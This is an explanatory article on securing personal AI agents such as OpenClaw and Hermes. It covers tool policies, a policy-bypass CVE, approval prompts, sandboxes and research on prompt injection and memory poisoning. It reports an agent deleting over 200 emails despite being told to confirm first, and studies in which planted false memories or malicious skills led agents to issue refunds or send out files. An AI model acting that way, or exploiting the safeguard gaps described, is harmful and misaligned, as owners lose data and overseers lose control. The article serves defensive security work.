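Repeating a task makes a rare mistake more likely. If each run has an independent 0.1% chance of deleting something important, the chance of at least one such mistake over a year of daily runs is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. The real rate could be higher or lower, and it may change from day to day because new downloads may bring new malicious text.

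Scheduling only the search is safer. A script-only job can list old installers every morning without calling a model or deleting anything, as long as the script only lists files. The owner can then ask for the deletion as a one-off action and be present if the agent chooses the wrong file.

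## How do the settings decide which tools a message can use?

An operator who doesn't want chat messages to trigger file deletion can hide the relevant tools from the model, have the software refuse calls to them, or instruct the model not to delete anything. Code enforces the first two, but the instruction works only if the model follows it.

### Hiding a tool, refusing a call and giving an instruction

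OpenClaw mostly hides tools, so a model that has fallen for an injected instruction has no terminal to call.

With refusal, the model can see the tool and try to use it, but the software doesn't run it. OpenClaw does this when a subagent's result starts a new turn for the parent agent. The parent's model keeps its usual list of tools, but if the rules for the original requester exclude one of them, OpenClaw rejects the call and reports that the tool isn't available. Refusal protects the machine as well as hiding does if the check is correct. However, the model receives the rejection and may try another way to get the same result.

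Operators can put instructions in `AGENTS.md`, a file that OpenClaw adds to the model's context. The FAQ on claw-stack, a third-party website, contrasts this file with tool policy, which prevents the agent from calling a denied tool whatever `AGENTS.md` contains. Without a policy, an injected instruction can override the operator's instructions.

Instructions are still useful for choices that a tool list can't express, such as "keep the printer installer". Skills are also instructions, so installing one that describes how to book train tickets in a browser doesn't give the agent a browser.

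### OpenClaw's profiles

An OpenClaw operator usually starts from a tool profile, a named list of permitted tools. OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy* shows what the profiles contained as of October 2026, and *Configuration — tools and custom providers* shows the much shorter lists from May.

| Profile | Contents in October 2026 | Tools in May | Tools in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| `minimal` | `session_status`, and `gateway` for maintenance only | 1 | 2 |
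| `messaging` | `message`, `ask_user`, `session_status`, `theme`, `gateway` for maintenance only, five tools for finding, reading and messaging sessions, three for external conversations, and three for subagents | 5 | 16 |
| `coding` | All file, terminal, code-execution, web-search, page-fetching, session and memory tools, plus scheduling, goals, questions to the user, skill editing, media tools, `theme`, and `gateway` for maintenance only | 23 | 39 |
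| `full` | Every core tool, and optional tools from enabled plugins | No limit | No limit |

The counts exclude tools from external servers. Leaving the profile unset also leaves the core tools unfiltered but, unlike `full`, no longer selects optional plugin tools. As of September 2026, setup gave new local installations the `coding` profile.

When the project changes which tools a profile includes, the profile's name in the configuration file stays the same. An agent set to `messaging` in May couldn't start subagents, but after an update, the same setting allowed it to.

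A profile's name is only a rough guide to the tools it includes. The `coding` profile leaves out the browser and the `message` tool but includes `conversations_send`, one of OpenClaw's tools for external conversations. A coding agent may therefore still be able to write to other people.

### The order of OpenClaw's rules

OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools*, as of November 2026, lists eight filters, which the software applies in this order:

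1. The tool profile.
2. The profile for the current model provider.
3. The global allow and deny lists.
4. The allow and deny lists for the provider.
5. The allow and deny lists for the particular agent.
6. That agent's lists for the provider.
7. The sandbox's lists, if the run is in a sandbox.
8. The subagent lists, if the run belongs to a subagent.

A later filter can remove more tools but can't restore one that an earlier filter removed. An allow list with anything in it blocks everything it doesn't name, and a denial always beats a permission. Suppose P is the profile's list, L₁ to Lₙ are the allow lists that apply, and D contains every tool on any applicable deny list. The run then gets the tools in

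(P ∩ L₁ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ) \ D,

that is, the tools that appear in P and in every allow list but not in D. To add a tool that the profile lacks, the operator uses a separate setting, `alsoAllow`, which enlarges P before the filtering starts.

An agent's own profile replaces the global profile instead of narrowing it. If the global profile is `minimal` and one agent has `coding`, that agent starts with all 39 tools. A global deny list is safer for a limit that should hold for every agent. The sandbox's lists are unsuitable for such a limit because they have no effect on runs outside a sandbox.

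The provider filters are useful when an agent can switch between models. An operator might trust a strong model with the terminal but limit a cheaper one to the `minimal` profile, because a malicious web page could more easily fool the cheaper model.

If the allow lists leave a run with no tools, OpenClaw stops before it sends anything to the model. This can happen when an agent's only permitted tool comes from a plugin that the operator hasn't enabled. The run fails visibly so that the agent doesn't carry on as a text-only chatbot.

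Per-sender rules, which aren't in the list of eight, can remove more tools depending on who started the run. Whoever deploys the gateway can then add one more limit, `tools.gatewayPolicy`, which is off by default. This policy must name each permitted tool, because OpenClaw rejects groups and wildcards there. For a tool with several actions, it must also name the permitted actions, so it can let the model list scheduled jobs but not create them.

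OpenClaw checks this policy again just before it runs a tool call, after any plugins have had a chance to alter the request, so a plugin can't turn a permitted action into a prohibited one and have it run. Changes to the policy require a restart. The policy limits only the model's tool calls, not people who administer the gateway directly.

### A configuration worked through

Suppose a family runs one OpenClaw agent outside a sandbox. The global profile is `coding`, and the global deny list includes `group:runtime`, which covers the terminal and code execution. The agent's own allow list contains `read`, `write`, `web_search` and `browser`. A per-sender rule denies a guest the file group.

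| Rule | Tools that remain |
|---|---|
| Profile `coding` | 39, including files and the terminal but no browser |
| Global denial of `group:runtime` | 36, without `exec`, `process` and `code_execution` |
| The agent's allow list | `read`, `write`, `web_search`, and `apply_patch` on compatible models |
| The guest's rule | For the guest, only `web_search`; for the owner, no change |

The operator asked for four tools and may get a different four. Allowing `write` also allowed `apply_patch`, and allowing `browser` had no effect because the profile had already left it out.

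Adding `browser` to `alsoAllow` would fix this, but the operator would have to do it in the global settings. As of September 2026, OpenClaw rejected a configuration with both `allow` and `alsoAllow` in the same scope, such as one agent's settings, and the family's agent already has an `allow` list. That list would still have to include the browser. Any other agent on the global profile would also get the browser unless its own rules excluded it.

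### The hardened baseline

OpenClaw publishes a "hardened baseline", a short configuration for operators to copy and then loosen. As of September 2026, it contained these settings:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `gateway.mode`, `gateway.bind` | `local`, `loopback` | The gateway accepts connections only from its own machine |
| `gateway.auth` | A long random token | Programs that connect to the gateway must present the token |
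| `session.dmScope` | `per-channel-peer` | Each sender on each channel gets a separate session |
| `tools.profile` | `messaging` | Sets the starting list of tools |
| `tools.deny` | `group:automation`, `group:runtime`, `group:fs`, `sessions_spawn`, `sessions_send` | Removes scheduling, gateway control, commands, files, new subagents and messages to other sessions |
| `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` | `true` | Keeps file tools inside the workspace |
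| `tools.exec` | `security: "deny"`, `ask: "always"` | Blocks terminal commands, with a prompt for each one if the operator lifts the block |
| `tools.elevated.enabled` | `false` | Stops commands from running outside a sandbox by special permission |
| `tools.sessions.visibility` | `agent` | Limits session tools to this agent's own sessions |
| `tools.agentToAgent.enabled` | `false` | Turns off ordinary access between agents |
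| `channels.whatsapp` | `pairing`, `requireMention: true` | New direct senders need approval, and group messages must mention the agent |

Several of these settings overlap. The `messaging` profile has no file or terminal tools, so denying those groups removes nothing at first. The denials matter if someone later changes the profile to `coding`. If they also delete the denials, the `fs` and `exec` settings still restrict the file and terminal tools.

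Denying `sessions_spawn` removed a tool that the agent would otherwise have had, because by October the `messaging` profile included the tools for starting and managing subagents. The denial would have been redundant in May, when the profile didn't include `sessions_spawn`. OpenClaw advises operators to deny spawning unless an agent needs to delegate. For agents that handle untrusted content, it advises denying `sessions_spawn`, `sessions_send`, `gateway` and `cron` together.

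With the October version of the profile, 13 of the 16 tools survive the baseline's denials:

- `message`, `ask_user`, `session_status` and `theme`
- `sessions`, `sessions_list`, `sessions_history` and `sessions_search`
- `sessions_yield` and `subagents`
- `conversations_list`, `conversations_send` and `conversations_turn`

This list protects the owner's files much better than it protects conversations. The baseline gives each sender a separate session, but the visibility value `agent` lets the session tools read all of the same agent's sessions. In May, OpenClaw warned that these sessions can include other users' sessions. The history tool shortens the record it returns but doesn't mask secrets.

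An agent on this baseline can therefore read private conversations, receive a stranger's forwarded text and send messages, which are the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. An operator with more than one sender should change the visibility to `self`, which limits the tools to the current session. OpenClaw's example of a family agent confines outgoing messages by setting both `allowWithinProvider` and `allowAcrossProviders` to false for the `message` tool. The example also permits only `read` and `message`, which excludes the three tools for external conversations.

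OpenClaw suggests starting from the baseline and re-enabling tools for each trusted agent. A later filter can't restore a tool that the global deny list removed, so adding `exec` to an agent's allow list isn't enough. The operator first has to remove `exec` from the global deny list, then deny it separately for every agent that should still lack the terminal. If the operator misses one of those agents and its profile includes the terminal, that agent could gain access to it.

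### Toolsets and presets in Hermes

Hermes has a simpler system. An operator chooses toolsets for each channel, and the agent gets all the tools in them except those the operator has switched off. Adding a toolset always widens the agent's permissions, whereas adding an allow list in OpenClaw narrows them.

Some toolsets are single groups, such as `file` or `terminal`. Composite toolsets combine several groups for a purpose. For example, `debugging` contains file, terminal and web tools. Hermes also has a preset for each platform, which Nous Research compared with the command-line preset in October 2026:

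| Preset | Difference from the command line |
|---|---|
| Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, email, SMS | None |
| Discord | Adds messaging and moderation tools, including bans and role changes if the agent's Discord account has those rights |
| Scheduled jobs | None |
| Programming interface (API server) | Removes questions, speech, desktop control and the shared task board |
| Webhooks | Keeps only search, page fetching, image analysis and questions |

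Messaging channels share tools with the command line, including those for files, the terminal, code execution, browsing, memory, skills, scheduling, delegation and desktop control. Some of these tools appear only once the operator has set up what they need, such as a browser. An operator who sets up a tool for use on the command line can therefore also make it available to Telegram messages.

To limit a channel's tools, the operator runs `hermes tools`, which opens a menu for switching individual tools on or off on each platform. The ready-made `safe` toolset would be enough for the question about the swimming pool's opening hours. It contains web search, page fetching, image analysis and image generation, but no file, terminal or code-execution tools.

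Two features can add more tools than the operator expects. The values `all` and `*` cover nearly every registered toolset, including those from plugins and external servers, so they also cover a server the operator adds later. Each external server also forms its own toolset. If a server shares its name with a built-in toolset, such as `web`, that name selects the tools of both.

### Settings with unexpected effects

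OpenClaw's policy identifies tools by name, and an operator can easily name too few or too many. Denying only `write` leaves `apply_patch` available, while denying `group:fs` also removes `read`.

Settings can also become outdated when a tool is renamed. OpenClaw, for example, changed the name of its image-inspection tool from `image` to `view_image`, and operators have to run `openclaw doctor --fix` to convert old entries. Until they do, a deny list that contains only the old name may not block the tool. An outdated allow list is safer because the agent only loses access to the tool.

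The list of tools in a group can grow. In May, `group:automation` contained the scheduler, the gateway tool and a tool for responding to periodic checks. By October it also contained `plugins`, which can install and remove plugins, and the setup helper `openclaw`. If an operator had denied the group, the denial automatically applied to both new tools, but an operator who had allowed it may have granted them without knowing. Denying tools by group and allowing them by name is therefore usually safer.

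Configuring a tool doesn't give the agent access to it. If an operator on the `messaging` profile lists approved commands in `tools.exec`, the agent still has no terminal, because OpenClaw uses those settings only to configure a terminal that the policy already permits. This mistake is safe, but switching to the `coding` profile to fix it adds more than 20 other tools along with the terminal. Setting `alsoAllow: ["exec"]` adds only the terminal.

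The `coding` and `messaging` profiles both allow tools from every external MCP server that the operator has configured, through an entry called `bundle-mcp`. An agent on the narrow-looking `messaging` profile could therefore delete documents or pay bills if a configured server provides tools for doing so. The `minimal` profile doesn't include this entry. Operators can also allow or deny individual server tools. One of OpenClaw's examples lets a research agent read documents but denies every tool whose name starts with `docs__delete_`.

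Such rules must use OpenClaw's name for the server, which may differ from the one in the configuration file. For example, OpenClaw changes "Outlook Graph" to `outlook-graph`, so a rule that denies "Outlook Graph" may match nothing. In a sandbox, the server's tools must also be on the sandbox's own allow list. Otherwise, the server starts normally but the model doesn't receive its tools.

One of OpenClaw's examples is hard to reconcile with its general rule that an allow list blocks everything it doesn't name. The example gives a support agent the `messaging` profile and an allow list that names only `slack`, yet OpenClaw describes the result as the messaging tools plus Slack.

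Checking which tools a session has is safer than working it out from the settings file. Typing `/tools` in the affected chat lists them, and `openclaw sandbox explain` shows the sandbox's rules. OpenClaw also suggests sending a message that requires a forbidden tool, but a refusal alone proves little because the model might have refused even with the tool available. The log is better evidence because, when a rule removes a tool, OpenClaw records which rule and which setting removed it.

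### When OpenClaw added tools after the filter

In early 2026, a correct configuration was not always enough. OSV's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), the project's advisory for the flaw numbered CVE-2026-44998, describes an error in how OpenClaw assembled an agent's tools. The software filtered its core tools through the operator's policy, then appended tools from bundled MCP and LSP sources without filtering them. (LSP, the Language Server Protocol, lets programs supply information about code to an editor.)

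As a result, a tool could reach the model even when the operator's profile, deny list, owner-only rule, sandbox policy or subagent policy excluded it. If an operator had connected a mail server's tools for one agent and denied them to another that read strangers' messages, the second agent could still have had them, and the configuration file would have looked correct.

The flaw affected versions before 2026.4.20 and mattered only if the operator had configured such a source and set a policy that should have restricted it. It didn't let strangers on the internet take over a gateway. The advisory rates it medium severity, at 4.8 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44998* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives 2.3 on the same version of the scoring system and 5.4 on an older one. These scores describe the flaw in general, and the damage to a particular operator depended on what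 the extra tools could do.

The repaired version applies the whole policy to the bundled tools before it adds them to the other tools. This closes the known route, but the protection still depends on developers sending every source of tools through the filter. A related gap appeared within months. GitLab's *GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf* (2026), published on 2 July, reports that one way of starting sessions through bundled MCP tools could fail to apply the list of denied tools.

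Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, offers a stronger design. A check when a tool is called can catch a forbidden tool however it got onto the list, and OpenClaw's optional deployment-wide policy now includes one. Operators can also rely less on the filter by configuring only the external servers that some agent needs, since the software can't add tools from a server that isn't configured.

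## Do approval prompts and sandboxes make it safe to leave more tools on?

The case for leaving most tools on is that nobody can predict what an owner will ask for next. Removing the terminal blocks thousands of harmless commands to prevent a few harmful ones, whereas an approval prompt holds back only the commands that look dangerous. A sandbox limits the damage from those the prompt misses. Nous Research recommends running a messaging agent's commands in a container or cloud sandbox, and says dangerous commands then don't need approval.

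Some evidence also suggests that fewer interruptions make an agent more useful. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who let a second model review the agent's actions completed about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. Keen users may have adopted the feature first, so it may not have caused the whole difference. But the benefit is plausible, and the argument then depends on how much the prompts and sandboxes catch.

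### How Hermes decides when to ask

Before Hermes runs a terminal command on the owner's machine, it compares the command's text with three lists. As of 25 November 2026, it refused commands on a fixed blocklist of catastrophic commands, such as those that wipe the whole disk, and nobody could override this. It also refused any command that matched the operator's own deny rules. It flagged commands for approval if they matched a longer list of dangerous patterns, including recursive deletion, changes to system settings, and downloading a script and running it immediately. It ran all other commands without asking for approval.

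The approval mode determines what happens to a flagged command:

| Mode | What Hermes does with a flagged command |
|---|---|
| `smart` (default) | A second model allows low-risk commands, refuses clearly dangerous ones and leaves uncertain ones to the owner |
| `manual` | Asks the owner every time |
| `off` | Runs the command |

The blocklist and the deny rules still apply when the mode is `off`. If Hermes asks for approval and the owner doesn't answer within 300 seconds, it denies the command and tells the agent not to retry on its own. The owner can request the command again in a new message. An older copy of the documentation, hosted by Gormes, gives `manual` as the default mode and 60 seconds as the limit, so someone who learned Hermes from an old guide may expect more approval prompts than they now get.

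By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the gateway's own machine without requiring an allowlist entry or an approval, according to its *Exec approvals* page (undated, but covering changes in version 2026.8.1). New local installations also start with the `coding` profile, so an accepted message can lead to a command without anyone seeing a prompt.

Once an operator turns them on, OpenClaw's approval prompts are stricter than Hermes's in some ways. OpenClaw can prompt for approval of every command that isn't on its allowlist. Choosing "always allow" approves only the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. OpenClaw also tries to detect whether a script has changed between approval and execution, and blocks it if it finds a change.

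### What pattern matching can't see

Hermes's approval check matches patterns in a command's text and doesn't evaluate the command's effect. Its published list has no pattern for uploading a file, so a command that sent a tax return to a stranger could run without an approval prompt. A command that overwrote one document by moving another onto it could also run without one. In its July 2026 security policy, Nous Research describes the check as a way to catch mistakes by a cooperative model, not hostile output.

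*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents, mostly coding agents, that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. In 52 of them, a filter judged a command by its wording and missed what the command did. People choose which problems to report, so 52 out of 290 isn't a failure rate, but it shows that the weakness has mattered in practice.

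A person reading the prompt can have the same difficulty. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, an agent builds a software project that depends on a malicious package. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the package's code reads the owner's SSH key and changes their shell settings.

Steps that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file has an unremarkable name, so nothing in the request shows that sending the report would break the user's rule.

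### Answering from a phone

On a messaging platform, Hermes posts the details of the command in the chat and waits for a reply, and "yes", "ok" or "go" approves it. The owner can answer while travelling, but has to judge a line of shell text on a small screen, away from the files it would change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products consist of a raw command on one line, which it describes as the least informative kind of prompt.

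Hossain and colleagues measured how much the contents of a prompt matter. They gave 80 volunteers a total of 960 requests to approve or deny, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt contained:

| Contents of the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
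| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but more information clearly went with fewer unsafe approvals. The volunteers didn't answer through a chat app. Still, the better prompts took them about twice as long to judge as the short description, and a full log is hard to read in a chat message on a phone.

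Nous Research's policy treats it as a vulnerability if someone outside the allowlist can answer an approval prompt, but it doesn't reserve approvals for the owner, so an accepted guest in the chat may be able to answer too. Typing `/yolo` in a Hermes chat turns off the prompts for that conversation. They stay off, even after a restart, until someone types it again or starts a new conversation.

### How often people approve without reading

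Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably safe, so this figure alone proves little. A better test is whether users notice a dangerous request.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

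Anthropic had an interest in these results, which it published to justify replacing most prompts with a model. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had nothing of their own to lose. An owner who gets two prompts a week may read them more carefully than a programmer who gets dozens in an afternoon. But even the early rate of 17% is so low that a prompt is a weak safeguard for a powerful tool.

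The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did better, rejecting 45% of unsafe requests with the shortest prompt. But their only task was judging requests, and half of those requests were unsafe. In ordinary use, unsafe requests are rare and the person wants the agent to finish. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, also suggests that repeated approval can reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

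*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the excessive ones.

Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They approved 67% of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that had to approve everything.

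Not all of these approvals were careless. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some presumably thought the call was a good idea. But the study illustrates an advantage of removing a tool, because a "never" rule blocked every action it covered, however tired or hurried the person was, while an "ask" rule left the decision for later.

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. For an inbox clean-up, asking the user to approve a list of emails to delete may therefore work better than asking them to approve each command.

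### A second model as the approver

Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It did worse in a smaller test described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its user's request. In these misses, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

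The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. An injected instruction on a web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer to approve a call.

Hermes's `smart` mode also uses a second model, but Anthropic's figures don't measure how well Hermes's model works. Anthropic's model checks shell commands unless a narrower rule already allows them. Hermes's model checks only commands that match a dangerous pattern, so it doesn't review an upload that matches none.

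For a work machine, Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* recommends switching from `smart` to `manual`, so that the owner sees every flagged command. But a distracted owner can then approve commands that the second model in `smart` mode would have refused as clearly dangerous. If owners behave like Anthropic's testers, `manual` could let more harmful commands through than `smart`.

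### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, posted about an OpenClaw agent that had deleted her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

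Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote, "Nothing humbles you like telling your OpenClaw, 'Confirm before acting'". The published accounts rely on her posts and screenshots. The OECD lists the case in its register of AI incidents as *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

She attributes this to compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. Compaction replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long for the model's context. The larger inbox may have filled the context, and the summary may have left out her instruction. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would not be unusual. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which compaction had removed an instruction, and 38 in which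 the model had ignored one. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that compaction has removed.

Yue's "confirm before acting" was text for the model to follow, not an approval setting enforced by the software. An enforced approval would have held each deletion until she answered, whether or not the model followed her instruction. Yan draws the same distinction from the incident. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been safer still, because Yue had asked only for suggestions.

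The general safeguards might not have saved her emails. Hermes's published patterns cover files, databases and system settings, but not deleting email through a mail service. A sandbox wouldn't have helped either if the agent still had access to her account.

### What each kind of sandbox separates

A sandbox separates the agent's commands from the owner's files and programs. How completely it does so depends on the type:

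| Sandbox | What it separates | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Files and running programs | The kernel, the core of the machine's operating system |
| Virtual machine | Files, programs and the kernel | The physical computer, and any folders the operator connects |
| Remote machine | The whole computer | Whatever accounts and network links the operator sets up |

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each agent in a small virtual machine because a program that exploits a kernel flaw might escape a container. In a virtual machine, the program would first reach only that machine's own kernel.

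When Hermes runs commands in a Docker container, it removes most administrator powers and limits the container to 256 processes. It also skips the check for dangerous commands, because the container is now the security boundary, but it still applies the operator's deny rules. Hermes keeps the check for commands run on a remote machine over SSH, which makes sense because a server can hold files as valuable as those on a laptop.

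A sandbox may contain only part of the agent. As of July 2026, choosing a container for Hermes's terminal also moved the file tools into it, but code execution, plugins, hooks and connections to external tool servers stayed on the host, the machine where Hermes itself ran. A source review that OpenClaw published in August found that Hermes could also run model-written Python in the terminal's container or remote machine, so operators need to check where their version runs code.

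Nous Research's alternative is to put the whole agent in a sandbox. Under its policy, this is the supported setup for an agent that reads the open web, incoming email or multi-user chats. Running such an agent with Hermes's default local terminal is unsupported, and so is relying on a sandboxed terminal to contain the rest of the agent. Many personal agents on messaging apps are presumably run in one of these two ways.

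### What a sandbox leaves exposed

Suppose an owner wants a sandboxed agent to sort the family photos. The operator has to mount the photo folder to make it available inside the container. If the agent can write to that folder, deleting a photo in the container deletes the original. In Hermes, moving the terminal into a container may even reduce protection, because it also switches off the check that would have flagged a recursive deletion. Nous Research's statement that destructive commands in a container can't harm the host isn't true of folders mounted with write access.

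OpenClaw's documentation from February 2026 warns that mounted folders bypass the sandbox's file system. OpenClaw refuses to mount some especially dangerous locations, such as system folders and the socket that controls Docker, but it can't determine which other folders matter to the owner.

Credentials can also let commands in the container affect things outside it. Hermes can forward the environment variables that a skill declares and mount a file that the skill needs, such as the token that logs in to a Google account. The file is read-only, so commands in the container can't alter the token, but they can still use it to do whatever it permits, which may include deleting documents on Google's servers.

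With network access, commands in the sandbox can also send out anything they can read. OpenClaw says that, as of August 2026, its sandboxes had no network access by default. Many jobs need it, however. The University of Cambridge advises its developers to start with a short list of permitted sites and extend it for each project. The developers keep the list with the project's code so a colleague can review every addition.

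A terminal in a container with no mounted folders, credentials or network is close to harmless, and an operator could reasonably leave it on for calculations. But that terminal can't sort photos or look up a calendar. For those jobs, the operator has to give it folders, credentials or network access, which are also what an attacker would want. Least privilege therefore applies to what the sandbox can access as much as to the list of tools.

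Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes them as safe, but each new ability needs configuring, and anything that needs the host or the network weakens the isolation. In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a sandbox was too strict for legitimate work, allowed too much within its limits, or both. When a command fails, some programs offer to run it again outside the sandbox. The owner then has to judge another approval prompt, and repeated offers encourage people to turn the sandbox off.

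Backups can reverse some of the damage that approval prompts and sandboxes don't prevent. Hermes has a checkpoint feature, off by default, that saves a copy of a project before file edits and destructive commands. The owner can restore the copy from the chat. Checkpoints are a good reason to leave more file tools on, but they can't recall a message or make a leaked password secret again.

### Where the two projects draw the boundary

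According to Nous Research's policy, only the operating system can contain a hostile model. Nous Research considers everything inside the agent's own process, including approval prompts, pattern scanners and lists of allowed tools, useful but not a boundary. OpenClaw relies more on enforcing tool policy in code and running commands separately from the gateway. In its view, putting the whole agent in one virtual machine protects the host but leaves the credentials, chat connections and shell together inside.

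OpenClaw makes this argument in a comparison with Hermes, a competing product. The findings come from reading both projects' source code as of 27 August 2026, not from attacking either one. Some go out of date quickly. For example, the comparison reported that certain unattended Hermes runs could approve flagged commands automatically, but by late November Hermes denied such commands by default in scheduled, one-off, webhook and API runs.

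The comparison also acknowledges that OpenClaw's sandboxing and command approvals are both off by default, so the separation it recommends exists only after an operator configures it. The documentation for version 2026.6.9 says the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary", although it limits the damage when a model makes a mistake.

Despite their differences, both projects accept that instructions can't contain the model, that approval prompts mainly prevent accidents, and that plugins run with the agent's full privileges. NVIDIA, which makes a sandbox that works with both agents, similarly says that the agent's software guides what it tries to do, while the infrastructure controls what it can do.

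Their remaining disagreement matters less once the operator has chosen the tools. If the agent has a terminal, Nous Research is right that restricting the rest of the tool list can't contain it. If the agent has only a calendar reader and a way to answer its owner, OpenClaw's policy check is much more effective, because the model has no general tool for getting around it. That check can still fail, as it did when OpenClaw added external tools after filtering, so a sandbox is still worthwhile. Even with a sandbox, the operator has to decide whether an agent with access to a mailbox should be able to delete the mail.

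## What do tests and incidents show about agents with these tools?

A stranger's email can make a mail agent's owner lose their bank's messages only if three things happen. The model must follow the email's instructions and produce a deletion call (influence), the software must carry out the call (permission), and the owner must lose something as a result (harm), which a backup may prevent.

Published tests often give a single "attack success rate" that could refer to any of the three. The difference matters because removing a tool changes only what the agent is permitted to do. The model may be fooled just as often, and the remaining tools can still do damage. *SafeClawBench* (2026) scores harm in an agent's text separately from harm in its sandbox. *LITMUS* (2026), which tested both OpenClaw and Hermes, found cases on each where what the agent said did not match what it did on the machine.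 A test that grades only the chat reply could therefore miss a harmful action or count one that never took place.

### False memories in a live OpenClaw

An agent that has saved a false note may act on it weeks later. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers ran an unspecified version of OpenClaw on a Mac mini, with access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the local files, and sent it prompts through Telegram. The accounts were their own and Stripe was in test mode, so the agent took real actions but nobody lost money.

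The researchers chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as refunding every recent customer, emailing out a passport scan or permanently deleting mail. In the control cases they sent only the request. In the others they first planted something lasting: a false fact, a false contact or rule in the files that describe the owner and agent, or a malicious skill. Then they sent a request that relied on it, usually in a new session. For example, they had the agent record a made-up habit of issuing refunds, and later asked for the usual refunds.

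The researchers ran 88 cases five times on each of four models. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, and they checked the outcome outside the chat, for instance in the receiving mailbox.

| What was planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| A false fact | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
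| A false contact or rule | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% |
| A malicious skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% |

Opus 4.6, the most cautious of the four models tested, accepted 75% of the false notes into its long-term memory. Once a note was there, the model carried out the harmful request 80% of the time, because the note made an unusual request look routine. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the exact rates are dated, but the mechanism probably still applies.

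Results for skills were more mixed and depended on whether the malicious part was text or a script. Opus 4.6 followed malicious text in 3.3% of runs, but it ran malicious code hidden in a script every time because it didn't read the script first. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the scripts and refused, but still ran 77% of them. A better model helps against malicious instructions it reads, but hardly at all against code it runs without reading.

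The researchers also tried defences on Sonnet 4.5. The best was a skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before any serious action. It cut the success rate of attacks using false facts from 89.2% to 17.5%, but attacks using malicious skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. The defence worked well only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they only installed it, attacks using false facts succeeded 71.7% of the time.

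In another defence, the agent was told to show the owner any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval. Averaged over the four models, the share of malicious changes that the agent saved fell from 87% to 5%. The share of legitimate changes saved also fell, from 100% to 13% or less. Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that an agent can't both learn freely and be safe from false memories. This seems a little too gloomy, since the test measured how many changes the agent saved without asking, and an owner who is asked about a legitimate change can approve it.

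All of these defences were text for the model to read, and the agent's tools stayed the same throughout, so the study shows a lot about influencing the agent but not what restricting its tools would do. A Stripe key that could only read payments would have blocked the refunds whatever the agent's memory contained, but the study didn't test one. The false notes came in direct messages to the agent, so the results don't show how often a web page or a forwarded message could have put them in the agent's memory.

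### Six agents and 205 risky requests

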